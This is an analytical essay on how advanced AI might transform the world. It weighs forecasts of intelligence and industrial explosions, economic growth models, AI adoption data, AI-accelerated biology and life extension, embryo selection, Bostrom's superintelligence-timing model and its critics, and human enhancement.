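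A forum post announcing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that the conclusion doesn't depend on a software feedback loop. According to the post, progress would be rapid once AI "meaningfully substitutes for human researchers", even if developers stopped adding computing power in the near term and algorithms improved more slowly than now. The argument depends mostly on that substitution. A model that writes good literature reviews but can't tell a promising experiment from a hopeless one adds little to research, however many copies of it run.

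Progress also grows more slowly than the amount of thinking behind it. Cotra's square-root rule for AI research implies that making progress ten times faster takes a hundred times the labour. With labour growing twentyfold a year, research would reach that pace in about a year and a half, or somewhat longer if ideas get harder to find. But the rule also implies that enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments, which is doubtful far outside the observed range. A study of whether a treatment keeps patients alive for five years takes five years. Mathematics and chip design could therefore advance very quickly while fields that depend on living things, large instruments or the weather speed up much less.

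### Robots that build robots

Most of the economy's physical work needs hands. The AI Frontiers essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since controlling a machine from a distance is itself a remote job. That seems right about control, but the robots would still have to be built, with fingers that can thread a needle ten thousand times without breaking.

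Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how AI might speed up physical production in three stages. At first, AI would direct human workers, for example by telling an untrained person through an earpiece which bolt to turn. This could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the physical work, and with current physical technology the total stock of robots and factories could double about once a year. Later still, machines that build things atom by atom could reproduce much faster. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week.

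Some invented numbers make the yearly figure easier to judge. Suppose a robot works 8,000 hours a year, and building another one takes 8,000 hours of robot work, including its share of the mines, factories and power stations. Each robot then makes one copy a year, so the number of robots doubles annually. If building a robot actually takes 40,000 hours, each robot needs five years to make a copy. The estimate depends on counting everything that goes into a robot, which is difficult. A factory that makes robots but buys their motors from human suppliers, for example, still depends on human labour.

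Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One possible reason is that software improves only when somebody has a new idea, and ideas get harder to find, while a robot factory can double by copying itself. Raw materials are the obvious limit. New mines often take a decade or more to open, although a lot of that time is spent waiting for permits and money.

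Present production is far below this. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and 570,000 robotic arms, with output doubling every eight years. Epoch warns that the humanoid trend starts from a tiny and unusual base. Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to a billion would take about 16 doublings, or eight years at the present rate and sixteen if each doubling takes a year.

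In the most comparable emergencies, such as mobilisation in the Second World War and drone production during the war in Ukraine, sudden demand made output grow only 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. With the same speed-up, output of robotic arms would still take about four to six years to double. But Epoch AI assumed that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers would run everything, so its figures seem to apply to industry before the industrial explosion, not during it.

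### What past accelerations can support

Growth has sped up enormously before. The economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output going back two million years. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that three periods of steady exponential growth described the data well:

| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|
| Foraging ("hunting") | about 224,000 years |
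| Farming | about 909 years |
| Industry | about 6.3 years |

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a new mode of growth were faster than industry by a similar factor, the world economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

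Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time is much less precise than it looks. Three modes provide only two jumps between modes, which is too few to estimate how much such jumps usually vary. Hanson added a third by counting the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier mode, though he noted that brain size isn't obviously comparable with economic output. He also fitted a different model, which adds four growth periods together. Its average error was 1.8 percent, against 1.7 percent for the model he preferred. By the same method, its next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. Choosing between two models that fit almost equally well can therefore change the forecast by a factor of up to about 150.

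The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years should also be treated with caution. In Hanson's preferred model, the world was still in a slow transition to that rate, and the new mode would contribute half of the total only around 2020. This implies growth of a little under 6 percent a year by then, but the world economy has recently grown by roughly 3 percent a year. Hanson had already found a weakness in the timing when he refitted the model using only data up to 1900. It then predicted 22-fold growth in output during the twentieth century, compared with the actual 37-fold, mainly because it put the transition forty years too late. The four-period model did far better on this test, predicting 35-fold growth.

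The data are another problem. For most of history nobody kept accounts, so the output figures are population estimates multiplied by an assumed income near subsistence. In a forum discussion, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller concedes that the data are so bad that it isn't obvious whether elaborate mathematics gives more insight than talking it over. By December 2000, Hanson was writing only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster growth mode within a century.

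That weaker claim seems fair. History shows that a growth rate can end after holding for thousands of years, but not that another acceleration is due or how fast it would be. The recent slowdown doesn't prove that growth won't accelerate again. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether the long acceleration or the recent stagnation is the better guide to future growth.

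### Workers that money can buy

A better argument for very fast growth is that machines could restore an old feedback loop. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop weakened in the twentieth century, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. If machines could do all the work that people do, their owners could once again turn output into workers, far faster than parents can raise a child.

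Suppose a machine worker costs $20,000 and earns its owner $40,000 a year after running costs. If the owner spends half of that on more machines, the workforce doubles every year. As the machines multiply, each one will probably earn less, but each may also cost less to build. Some machines can do research that makes the rest more productive, so the growth rate could rise over time.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examined about a dozen arguments for and against explosive growth, which they defined as growth ten times faster than is typical in today's most advanced economies. Those economies grow by 2 or 3 percent a year, so the threshold is between 20 and 30 percent. At 30 percent, an economy doubles in about two years and eight months and becomes nearly fourteen times as large in a decade.

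Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by the end of this century. They complained that critics who say physical limits or scarce inputs will soon stop growth seldom calculate how much growth those limits would allow first. They also warned against high confidence in their own estimate, partly because it uses economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. An even chance over about 75 years is also a much weaker claim than a prediction that growth will explode soon after AI can do research.

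### Weak links

The best economic objection is that growth would be held back by the tasks machines can't yet do. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, sets out this argument. Such tasks are weak links, which limit the output of a whole economy because other tasks can't easily replace them. The paper gives farming as a precedent. Machines made farmers vastly more productive, but people can eat only so much, so farming shrank as a share of the economy and growth came to depend on everything else.

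Suppose an economy of 100 workers needs every task in fixed proportions, and machines become able to do 90 of the jobs for nothing. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining jobs, ten times as many people do that work, and output rises tenfold. It can't rise further until somebody automates more tasks or makes the remaining workers more productive, even if the machines become a million times better at what they already do. If the displaced workers can't do the remaining jobs, output doesn't rise at all.

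Real economies are more flexible than that. Economists measure the flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which shows how much users shift from one input to another when the relative price changes. It is zero when the proportions are fixed. In a simple model where labour is the only scarce input and displaced workers can move freely, the greatest possible increase in output is

(1 / share of tasks still done by people)^(1 / (1 − elasticity))

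as long as the elasticity is below 1.

| Elasticity | Half of tasks free | 90 percent of tasks free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Even if weak links hold growth back, the ceiling could be ten times or ten thousand times, depending on a number that nobody knows for an economy full of capable machines.

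Weak links also limit the level output can reach more directly than they limit its growth rate. A tenfold rise in output over fifty years needs growth of less than 5 percent a year. If automation produced the same rise in ten years, growth would average 26 percent a year, within the explosive range. If tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, sustaining 30 percent annual growth would require the share of work left to people to shrink by about 23 percent every year. That could happen if AI learned new jobs quickly, but probably not if the last jobs were the hardest to automate or the law reserved them for people.

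Charles Jones has since studied past automation in US industries with Christopher Tonetti. They expect any acceleration to be much more gradual than simple models of full automation imply. Even after machines do most tasks, the remaining tasks would be weak links that hold back output, because the human labour they rely on improves slowly. Past automation is only limited evidence for this, since no earlier machine could learn nearly any job.

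### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a coming explosion in economic growth. He treated the substitution of information for other inputs as the key question. Hanson describes one of Nordhaus's simulations in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The amount of labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more effective every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though innovation doesn't, because capital slowly replaces labour and receives a growing share of income.

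Economists can test a model like this against real statistics. If it is right, productivity growth should be rising, and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital should be heading towards 100 percent. According to Hanson, four of the six predictions in the first version had the wrong sign. A later forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, reports that productivity growth was slowing, and that Nordhaus concluded that no singularity was near, meaning before 2100.

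Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that computers had not set off an explosion by the time he wrote. They are much weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because they can detect only changes large enough to show in the whole economy. An imaginary transition in Hanson's paper illustrates the problem. In 2041 a new growth mode raises the growth rate by 6 percent of its previous level, say from 3 percent a year to 3.18, which any statistician would put down to noise. The year before, the effect was less than a fifteenth as large. Within six years of that first sign, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Nordhaus's tests would have given almost no warning. The speed is far-fetched, but the tests could also miss the early stages of a slower transition, since anything that starts as a thousandth of the economy has to double about ten times before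 it is as large as the rest.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even very capable AI would change the economy suddenly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) compares AI to electricity, and they expect its effects to be profound but to take decades.

In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, using programming as the example. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users adopt it, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and institutions reorganise around it, which for software might mean programs tailored to each user. A breakthrough speeds up the first stage but may leave the others almost as slow as before.

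Electrification shows how long the last stage can take. Power stations were selling electricity in the early 1880s, but American factories became much more productive only in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else as it was. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, and they usually waited for the old factory to wear out before doing so.

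In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improving AI wouldn't remove such obstacles, because most of them lie outside the AI. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. Earlier technology has already sped up many of the tasks that AI does well, so the remaining delays often come from regulation or the need for approval. In competitive fields, some gains also cancel out. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write ten times as many documents, the judge has more to read and the case takes no less time.

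Narayanan and Kapoor have since answered the claim that people are already adopting AI at record speed by pointing out that access is not the same as use. Almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. The service reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only 200 million a year later. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. All these figures are from 2025 or before, and the tools have improved greatly since. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that instant access has probably made adoption slightly faster than for earlier technologies.

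Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for misuse. They wrote in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, which is slow, before causing harm. They were replying to Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but thought the dangers of AI abnormal. Harmful uses could therefore arrive suddenly even if useful ones arrive gradually.

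The sharpest disagreement is with the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group says it expects a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that arguments about what AI can't do become moot. The two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI Futures Project expects radical change within a decade, possibly including superintelligence and factories that build at the molecular scale, while the other group expects gradual yearly improvement.

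Electricity is a weaker precedent here than it was for earlier software. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI could plan how to reorganise a factory around itself, train the staff and answer their questions at any hour. It could also run a new company that has no old habits to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for obstacles that people keep in place deliberately, such as planning inquiries, which a company has no right to skip however intelligent its AI is. But a government that fears losing to a rival may abolish those inquiries, so this part of their argument is partly a forecast about politics. They say that the limits on AI should be external to it, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

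### Adoption and output in 2026

Individuals have taken up AI quickly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use of generative AI in the United States at 62 percent in May 2026. That figure counts someone who asks for a recipe once a month the same as someone who works with AI all day. It may also miss people who use AI inside other programs without thinking of it as AI.

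Firms are adopting AI more slowly than the models are improving. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to responses to the same Census question, cited in August by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that constant pace, AI would reach every firm in about thirteen more years. This is faster than electrification, but a firm counts as a user long before it has reorganised anything. Big companies are further along. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

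AI has advanced furthest in programming, which looks a lot like a weak-link economy. MIT Sloan reports that a 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it.

Kapoor and Narayanan support their view with Thompson's observation that economic growth had so far been average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. This is evidence against forecasts of mass unemployment by now, but hardly any against Erdil and Besiroglu, who expect explosive growth only after AI can do most economically valuable work.

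Robot production should speed up before growth in total output, which would be among the last figures to change. If output of robotic arms began to double every year instead of every eight, and robots were doing most of the work of making them, the industrial feedback loop would have started, even if the national accounts did not yet show faster growth.

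## How human bodies could change

AI would probably speed up biology less than it would speed up software development, because biology depends on slow experiments with living things. But most forecasts of radically altered bodies depend on AI doing biology, because changes such as an end to ageing need discoveries that human scientists haven't made.

### Amodei's compressed century

The most developed forecast comes from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He assumes "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that it would help biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

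Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. They are usually new ways to measure living things or intervene in them, such as CRISPR, a tool for editing chosen genes. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. A small number of researchers make most of them, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool.

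That delay is weaker evidence than it looks. Biologists knew of many other bacterial oddities in the 1980s, and most never became useful. Researchers still have to grow cells to find out which ones work.

Amodei accepts that working with living things limits how fast research can go. If a discovery needs five six-month experiments, each depending on the result of the last, it will take two and a half years at any level of intelligence, although a thousand such projects could run in parallel. He is therefore more open to a thousand years of progress in a decade than to a century of progress in one year. A critic on LessWrong objected that *Machines of Loving Grace* seems to assume AI would stay only a bit smarter than the smartest humans throughout the period. In a footnote to the essay, Amodei grants that AI would probably keep improving, but he expects this to matter less once experiments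 are the bottleneck.

Clinical trials are the other slow step. Amodei argues that they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thinks about a year per drug is realistic for treatments that work very well. But the COVID vaccines were unusually easy to test, because enough unvaccinated volunteers caught the disease within weeks to show that the vaccines worked, and nothing comparable exists for ageing. Amodei says the decade might bring the end of most cancer and a human lifespan of 150 years, though he admits that nobody might know by the end of it whether lifespans had increased that much.

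The 5 to 10 years haven't begun, because they start only when powerful AI exists. In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he still thought its arrival was likely if the trend held for another year or two, but he had become more worried about regulators. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system, and he expects AI to "jam or overload" that system unless governments reform it. He wants them to decide now what evidence would let computer models replace some animal tests, set doses, and stand in for part of a trial's control group.

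If drugs still take seven to eight years to reach patients, one that AI invents in the third year of the compressed decade will arrive at the end of it, and any invented later will arrive after it's over. Scientists might then know what a century of research would have taught them while hospitals still mostly used old treatments.

### The arithmetic of ageing

From about the age of 30, a person's risk of dying within the year doubles roughly every eight years. Halving the risk at every age would therefore give a 68-year-old the risk of a 60-year-old, and add about eight years to life expectancy. Dividing the risk by k would add about 8 × log₂(k) years.

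| Change in risk at every adult age | Years gained |
|---|---|
| Down by a fifth (about what curing all cancer would do) | 2.6 |
| Down by two fifths (cancer and heart disease) | 5.9 |
| Halved | 8 |
| Down by nine tenths | 27 |

The first two rows are calculated as if cancer and heart disease each caused a fifth of deaths, which is about right for the United States, though the shares vary with age. The gains are small because somebody who survives cancer at 80 still has the heart, brain and kidneys of an 80-year-old. To raise life expectancy from 75 to 150 this way, doctors would have to cut the risk of death at every age to about 1/660 of its present level.

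Slowing ageing itself would extend life far more. If the yearly risk of dying is 1 in 1,000 at age 30 and doubles every eight years, the most common age of death is about 81. If a treatment made the risk double every sixteen years instead, the most common age of death would be about 117.

Amodei defends his figure of 150 years partly by pointing out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, so another doubling would be on trend. But the first doubling came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, a gain that can't be repeated. He seems to put too much weight on the trend, since he concedes that another doubling would require different methods.

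If ageing stopped, a person's yearly risk of death would stay constant, and their expected remaining life in years would be 1 divided by that risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses the risk for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives roughly 1,400 years. Recent American death rates for everyone aged 15 to 24, healthy or not, are close to 80 per 100,000, which gives 1,250 years. The rate for American children aged 5 to 14, about 15 per 100,000, would give nearly 6,700 years.

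A minority of very long lives raises these averages. At a constant yearly risk of 0.07 percent, half of people would die within about 990 years. The calculation also assumes the world stays as safe as a rich country at peace. An additional 0.1 percent yearly chance of dying in a general catastrophe would cut the average from 1,400 years to under 600.

Nothing in the death statistics so far suggests that ageing is slowing down. *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (Jay Olshansky and colleagues, 2024) examined the longest-lived populations between 1990 and 2019. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), average life expectancy rose but maximum lifespan did not. Deaths instead became concentrated in a narrower range of ages. The study found that survival to 100 is unlikely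 to exceed 15 percent for women and 5 percent for men, according to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*.

Life expectancy gains have slowed in rich countries because so few young people die there that almost all further gains have to come from lower death rates among the old. Raising life expectancy by three years every decade, which the study counts as radical, would require cutting death rates at all ages by about 2.6 percent a year indefinitely. Olshansky told TIME (2024) that his group had predicted the slowdown in 1990, so the theory has passed one test.

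Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* objects that these trends come from an era when medicine treated the diseases of old age one at a time, while companies are now trying to treat ageing directly. The objection is fair, since the data can't rule out gains from treating ageing itself. Olshansky makes the same exception, calling radical life extension implausible unless somebody slows biological ageing. So the study doesn't contradict Amodei, but it shows how much of his forecast depends on slowing ageing, which has never been done in humans.

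### Trials in people

The AI-designed drug furthest along in development is rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of older people that scars the lungs. Its developers used AI to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and then to generate a molecule to block it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, they took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for the safety studies that precede human trials. They then tested it for safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

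The phase 2a trial, published in 2025, involved 71 patients in China. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, doctors randomly assigned patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. The main measure of breathing was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group. Adverse events were about as common on the placebo as on the drug, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, though some patients had liver problems.

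An improvement is striking in a disease that normally only gets worse. But each group had about 18 people and treatment lasted three months, so a few unusual patients could have produced much of the difference. The developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced in July that a phase 3 trial had begun. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* had reported that the company would skip the usual larger phase 2b study in China, which saves time but leaves more questions for phase 3. Insilico's chief executive told Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, that the aim was to beat standard treatment and change the course of the disease.

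The timetable supports Amodei's account of the bottlenecks. Discovery took a year and a half, while human testing began around the start of 2022 and was still under way in 2026. By the arithmetic above, even a complete cure for one uncommon lung disease would hardly change average lifespan.

Partial cellular reprogramming aims to make old cells work like young ones without losing their identity. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi showed that four genes could turn a mature mouse cell back into something like an embryonic one. If the genes are left on for too long in a living animal, cells lose their identity and can form tumours. Partial reprogramming tries to avoid this by switching on some of the genes briefly. *Reprogramming to Recover Youthful Epigenetic Information and Restore Vision* (Lu et al., 2020) describes using three of them to restore some sight in mice with glaucoma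 or damaged optic nerves.

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Life Biosciences to test the same three genes in people with glaucoma or a stroke-like injury of the optic nerve. A virus carries the genes into the eye, where they are active only while the patient takes a particular antibiotic. The small phase 1 trial mainly tests safety. The eye is a sensible place to begin because it is small and fairly isolated from the rest of the body. Success there would still be far from making a whole person younger, which would require the treatment to reach the heart, blood vessels and brain without causing cancer in any of them.

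### Choosing and editing genes

Parents could also choose what their children inherit. In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs, reads the embryos' DNA and implants the one with the best predicted traits. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated how much this might raise IQ. They assumed that a test could read all the relevant genetic differences between sibling embryos, and that those differences had a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points.

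| Embryo chosen | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |

Choosing the best of a thousand embryos instead of the best of ten would only about double the gain in IQ. Choosing the best of ten in each of five generations would raise IQ much more, by up to about 65 points.

Real tests are far from perfect. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 points with the predictors available at the time. The gain grows with the square root of the share of genetic variation that a test captures, so a test that captures a quarter of that variation gives half the gain shown in the table. In 2024 The Guardian reported that staff at the start-up Heliospect Genomics claimed a gain of more than six points for the best of ten embryos,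 which would require a test that captures about a quarter of the variation. Even if the claim is right, many couples going through IVF get fewer than ten usable embryos, and six points is small compared with the ordinary differences between siblings.

Editing could go further, because it isn't limited to the variants the parents have. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos, in which he had tried to disable a single gene to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison. Intelligence is much harder to edit, since it depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and researchers often know only roughly where in the genome each one is. But Visscher and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable Polygenic Editing*, calculated that a few edits could greatly reduce a person's risk of conditions such as Alzheimer's or heart disease, and cited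 predictions that the technique would be feasible within three decades.

The larger problem with this route is that children take a long time to grow up. A child selected as an embryo in 2027 would be 25 in 2052. Even if every AI company adopted the longest wait between model generations that Amodei has recommended, there could be 100 to 150 generations in that time. Scientists might shorten the human cycle by growing eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, which would allow several rounds of selection in the laboratory before anyone is born. This technique has produced healthy mice but not yet a human baby. The child would still need two decades to become a scientist.

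Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom mentions their proposal that genetically engineered geniuses could later help the planet through the transition. Their plan makes sense only if the ban lasts a generation or more.

### Which changes could be undone

Reprogramming is harder to reverse than treatment with a pill. If the pill rentosertib turns out to harm the liver, its makers can withdraw it, and most people who took it will be much as they were before. In reprogramming, stopping the antibiotic switches the genes off, but it doesn't remove them from the cells or cure a tumour they have started.

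An edit made in an embryo ends up in nearly every cell of the body, and nobody knows how to reverse that in an adult. The person can then pass the edit to their children. A single edit is less permanent for the species than for the person. A parent with one altered copy of a gene passes it to half of their children on average, and as long as laboratories keep a record of the original sequence, someone could in principle restore it in the next generation. Going back would be much harder if nearly everybody had been edited and too few unedited people remained for comparison.

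An anti-ageing treatment might cause the change that is hardest to undo, even though it looks the easiest to stop. Suppose a yearly injection keeps people biologically 25. Anyone can refuse it and begin to age, but a 300-year-old who does so will die within several decades, so hardly anyone would refuse. A government that withdrew the injection would be condemning all its voters to age and die.

About 62 million people now die each year. At a constant annual risk of death of 0.07 percent, fewer than 6 million would, and births would have to fall by more than 95 percent to keep the population steady. Schools would almost disappear, pensions would make no sense, and whoever owned land or held senior jobs when the treatment arrived might keep them for centuries. Such a society could return to 80-year lives only if most of its members agreed to die.

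### Whether delay costs more lives than it saves

If superintelligence could end ageing, delaying it would mean that more people die before the cure arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom weighs those deaths against the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die of their disease.

His simplest model gives people 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

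(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If it would add only 20 years, because ageing proves intractable, the limit drops to 33 percent. Almost all of the argument's force therefore comes from the 1,400.

The model becomes more useful when people can wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death now (1/40), m₁ the risk afterwards (1/1,400), and s the rate at which safety work shrinks the danger. By Bostrom's formula, waiting stops paying once the danger falls to

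(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

The table applies this to a danger that starts at 50 percent.

| Fall in danger per year | Launch when danger reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | already below the limit | none |
| 5 percent | 32 percent | 8.8 years |
| 20 percent | 9.8 percent | 7.3 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 3.9 years |
| 90 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.7 years |

When safety progress is very slow, the best choice under the model is to launch early, because waiting reduces the risk so little. In the first row, this means accepting an even chance of killing everyone alive. Bostrom's more elaborate versions add a preference for sooner over later, a better quality of life afterwards and some aversion to risk, and in most of them a modest delay is still best. He also expects safety work to go fastest once a finished system exists to study. He summarises his view as "swift to harbor, slow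 to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

The launch date of superintelligence matters less if medicine can improve without it. Bostrom supposes people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for safety would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does today. He thinks AI just below the level he has in mind is unlikely to produce such a breakthrough quickly, partly because clinical trials take time. But he declines to define that level, and Amodei expects machines only somewhat better than the best scientists to extend the human lifespan to 150 years. If Amodei is right, people could get the medicine from those machines without hurrying to build anything more intelligent.

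Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, is appalled that the paper counts only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work put enormous weight on future generations, and by that standard even a small extra chance of extinction outweighs a long delay. Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He thinks the average person would find it mad to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but the model's assumptions about people's wishes are no better supported.

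Haggstrom's third complaint is about consent, which Bostrom doesn't discuss. A heart patient decides for himself and risks only his own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, including the lives of people who would have refused. This weakens the surgery analogy. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy do, so many people would refuse. Haggstrom would ask for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

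Bostrom had partly conceded the first complaint in advance. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves future generations for later work and says that it doesn't by itself support any policy. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, he added that he would defend its standpoint only as one part of a more plausible view, not as the correct one. A critic there predicted that people would still quote it as a general case for acceleration. That seems likely, because the surgery metaphor is much easier to remember than the qualifications.

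### Dignity and the enhanced

Several philosophers would object to some of these treatments even if they were safe and effective. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Jürgen Habermas was concerned with parents who design their children. A daughter can come to reject the way her parents raised her, but she can't reject the genes they chose for her in the same way. Habermas feared that she might not see herself as the sole author of her life, and that she and the people who designed her could never be equals. He made an exception for preventing serious disease because he thought doctors could safely assume the child would agree.

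Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a nature all humans share, and that the belief in equality might not survive if some people moved far beyond it. Nicholas Agar, in *Humanity's End* (2010), accepted moderate enhancement but rejected the radical kind. He argued that people value their friendships, sports and arts as creatures of roughly human ability, so someone altered beyond recognition might lose what had made life worth improving. He also feared that posthumans might claim a higher moral status and feel entitled to sacrifice ordinary people.

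Bostrom had answered arguments of the first two kinds in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He distinguished dignity as moral status, which every person has, from dignity as a quality, such as composure or nobility, which people have in different degrees. He argued that posthumans could have both without taking either from anyone else. Western societies have already extended full moral status to people they once excluded, and he saw no reason why they couldn't extend it to posthumans too. Against Habermas, he argued that a child whose parents chose her genes is no less free than one whose genes came from chance, since neither child chose her own genes.

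That reply works well for general advantages such as health or a good memory, which would help in almost any life a child might later want, but less well for a boy whose parents picked his genes to make him a violinist. Habermas's objection doesn't apply to an adult who decides to take a drug against ageing, and most of the changes Amodei forecasts are ones that adults would choose for themselves in this way.

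Fukuyama's worry depends on how large the gap between enhanced and ordinary humans becomes. A few IQ points from embryo selection would be small compared with the variation that already exists, but a minority with 65 extra points and 1,400-year lives would be something new. Bostrom's examples of widening moral status offer limited reassurance in that case, because in each of them a powerful group decided whether to include a weaker one. Here, posthumans would decide whether to include ordinary humans.

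## How human minds could be joined to machines or copied

Embryo selection and anti-ageing drugs would leave people thinking with neurons. Even a very active neuron sends only a few hundred signals a second, while a computer chip switches billions of times a second. People who want humans to keep up with superintelligence have therefore proposed surgically linking living brains to computers, so that a person thinks partly with the machine. They have also proposed scanning a brain and running a detailed model of it, which would move or copy the person's mind into software.

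### The plan to merge

Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s, robots about the size of blood cells will travel through the brain's capillaries and connect the neocortex, the outer part that handles abstract thought, to artificial layers running in the cloud. Nobody has built such a robot. Kurzweil compares the added layers to the growth of the neocortex in our ancestors, which gave them language and art.

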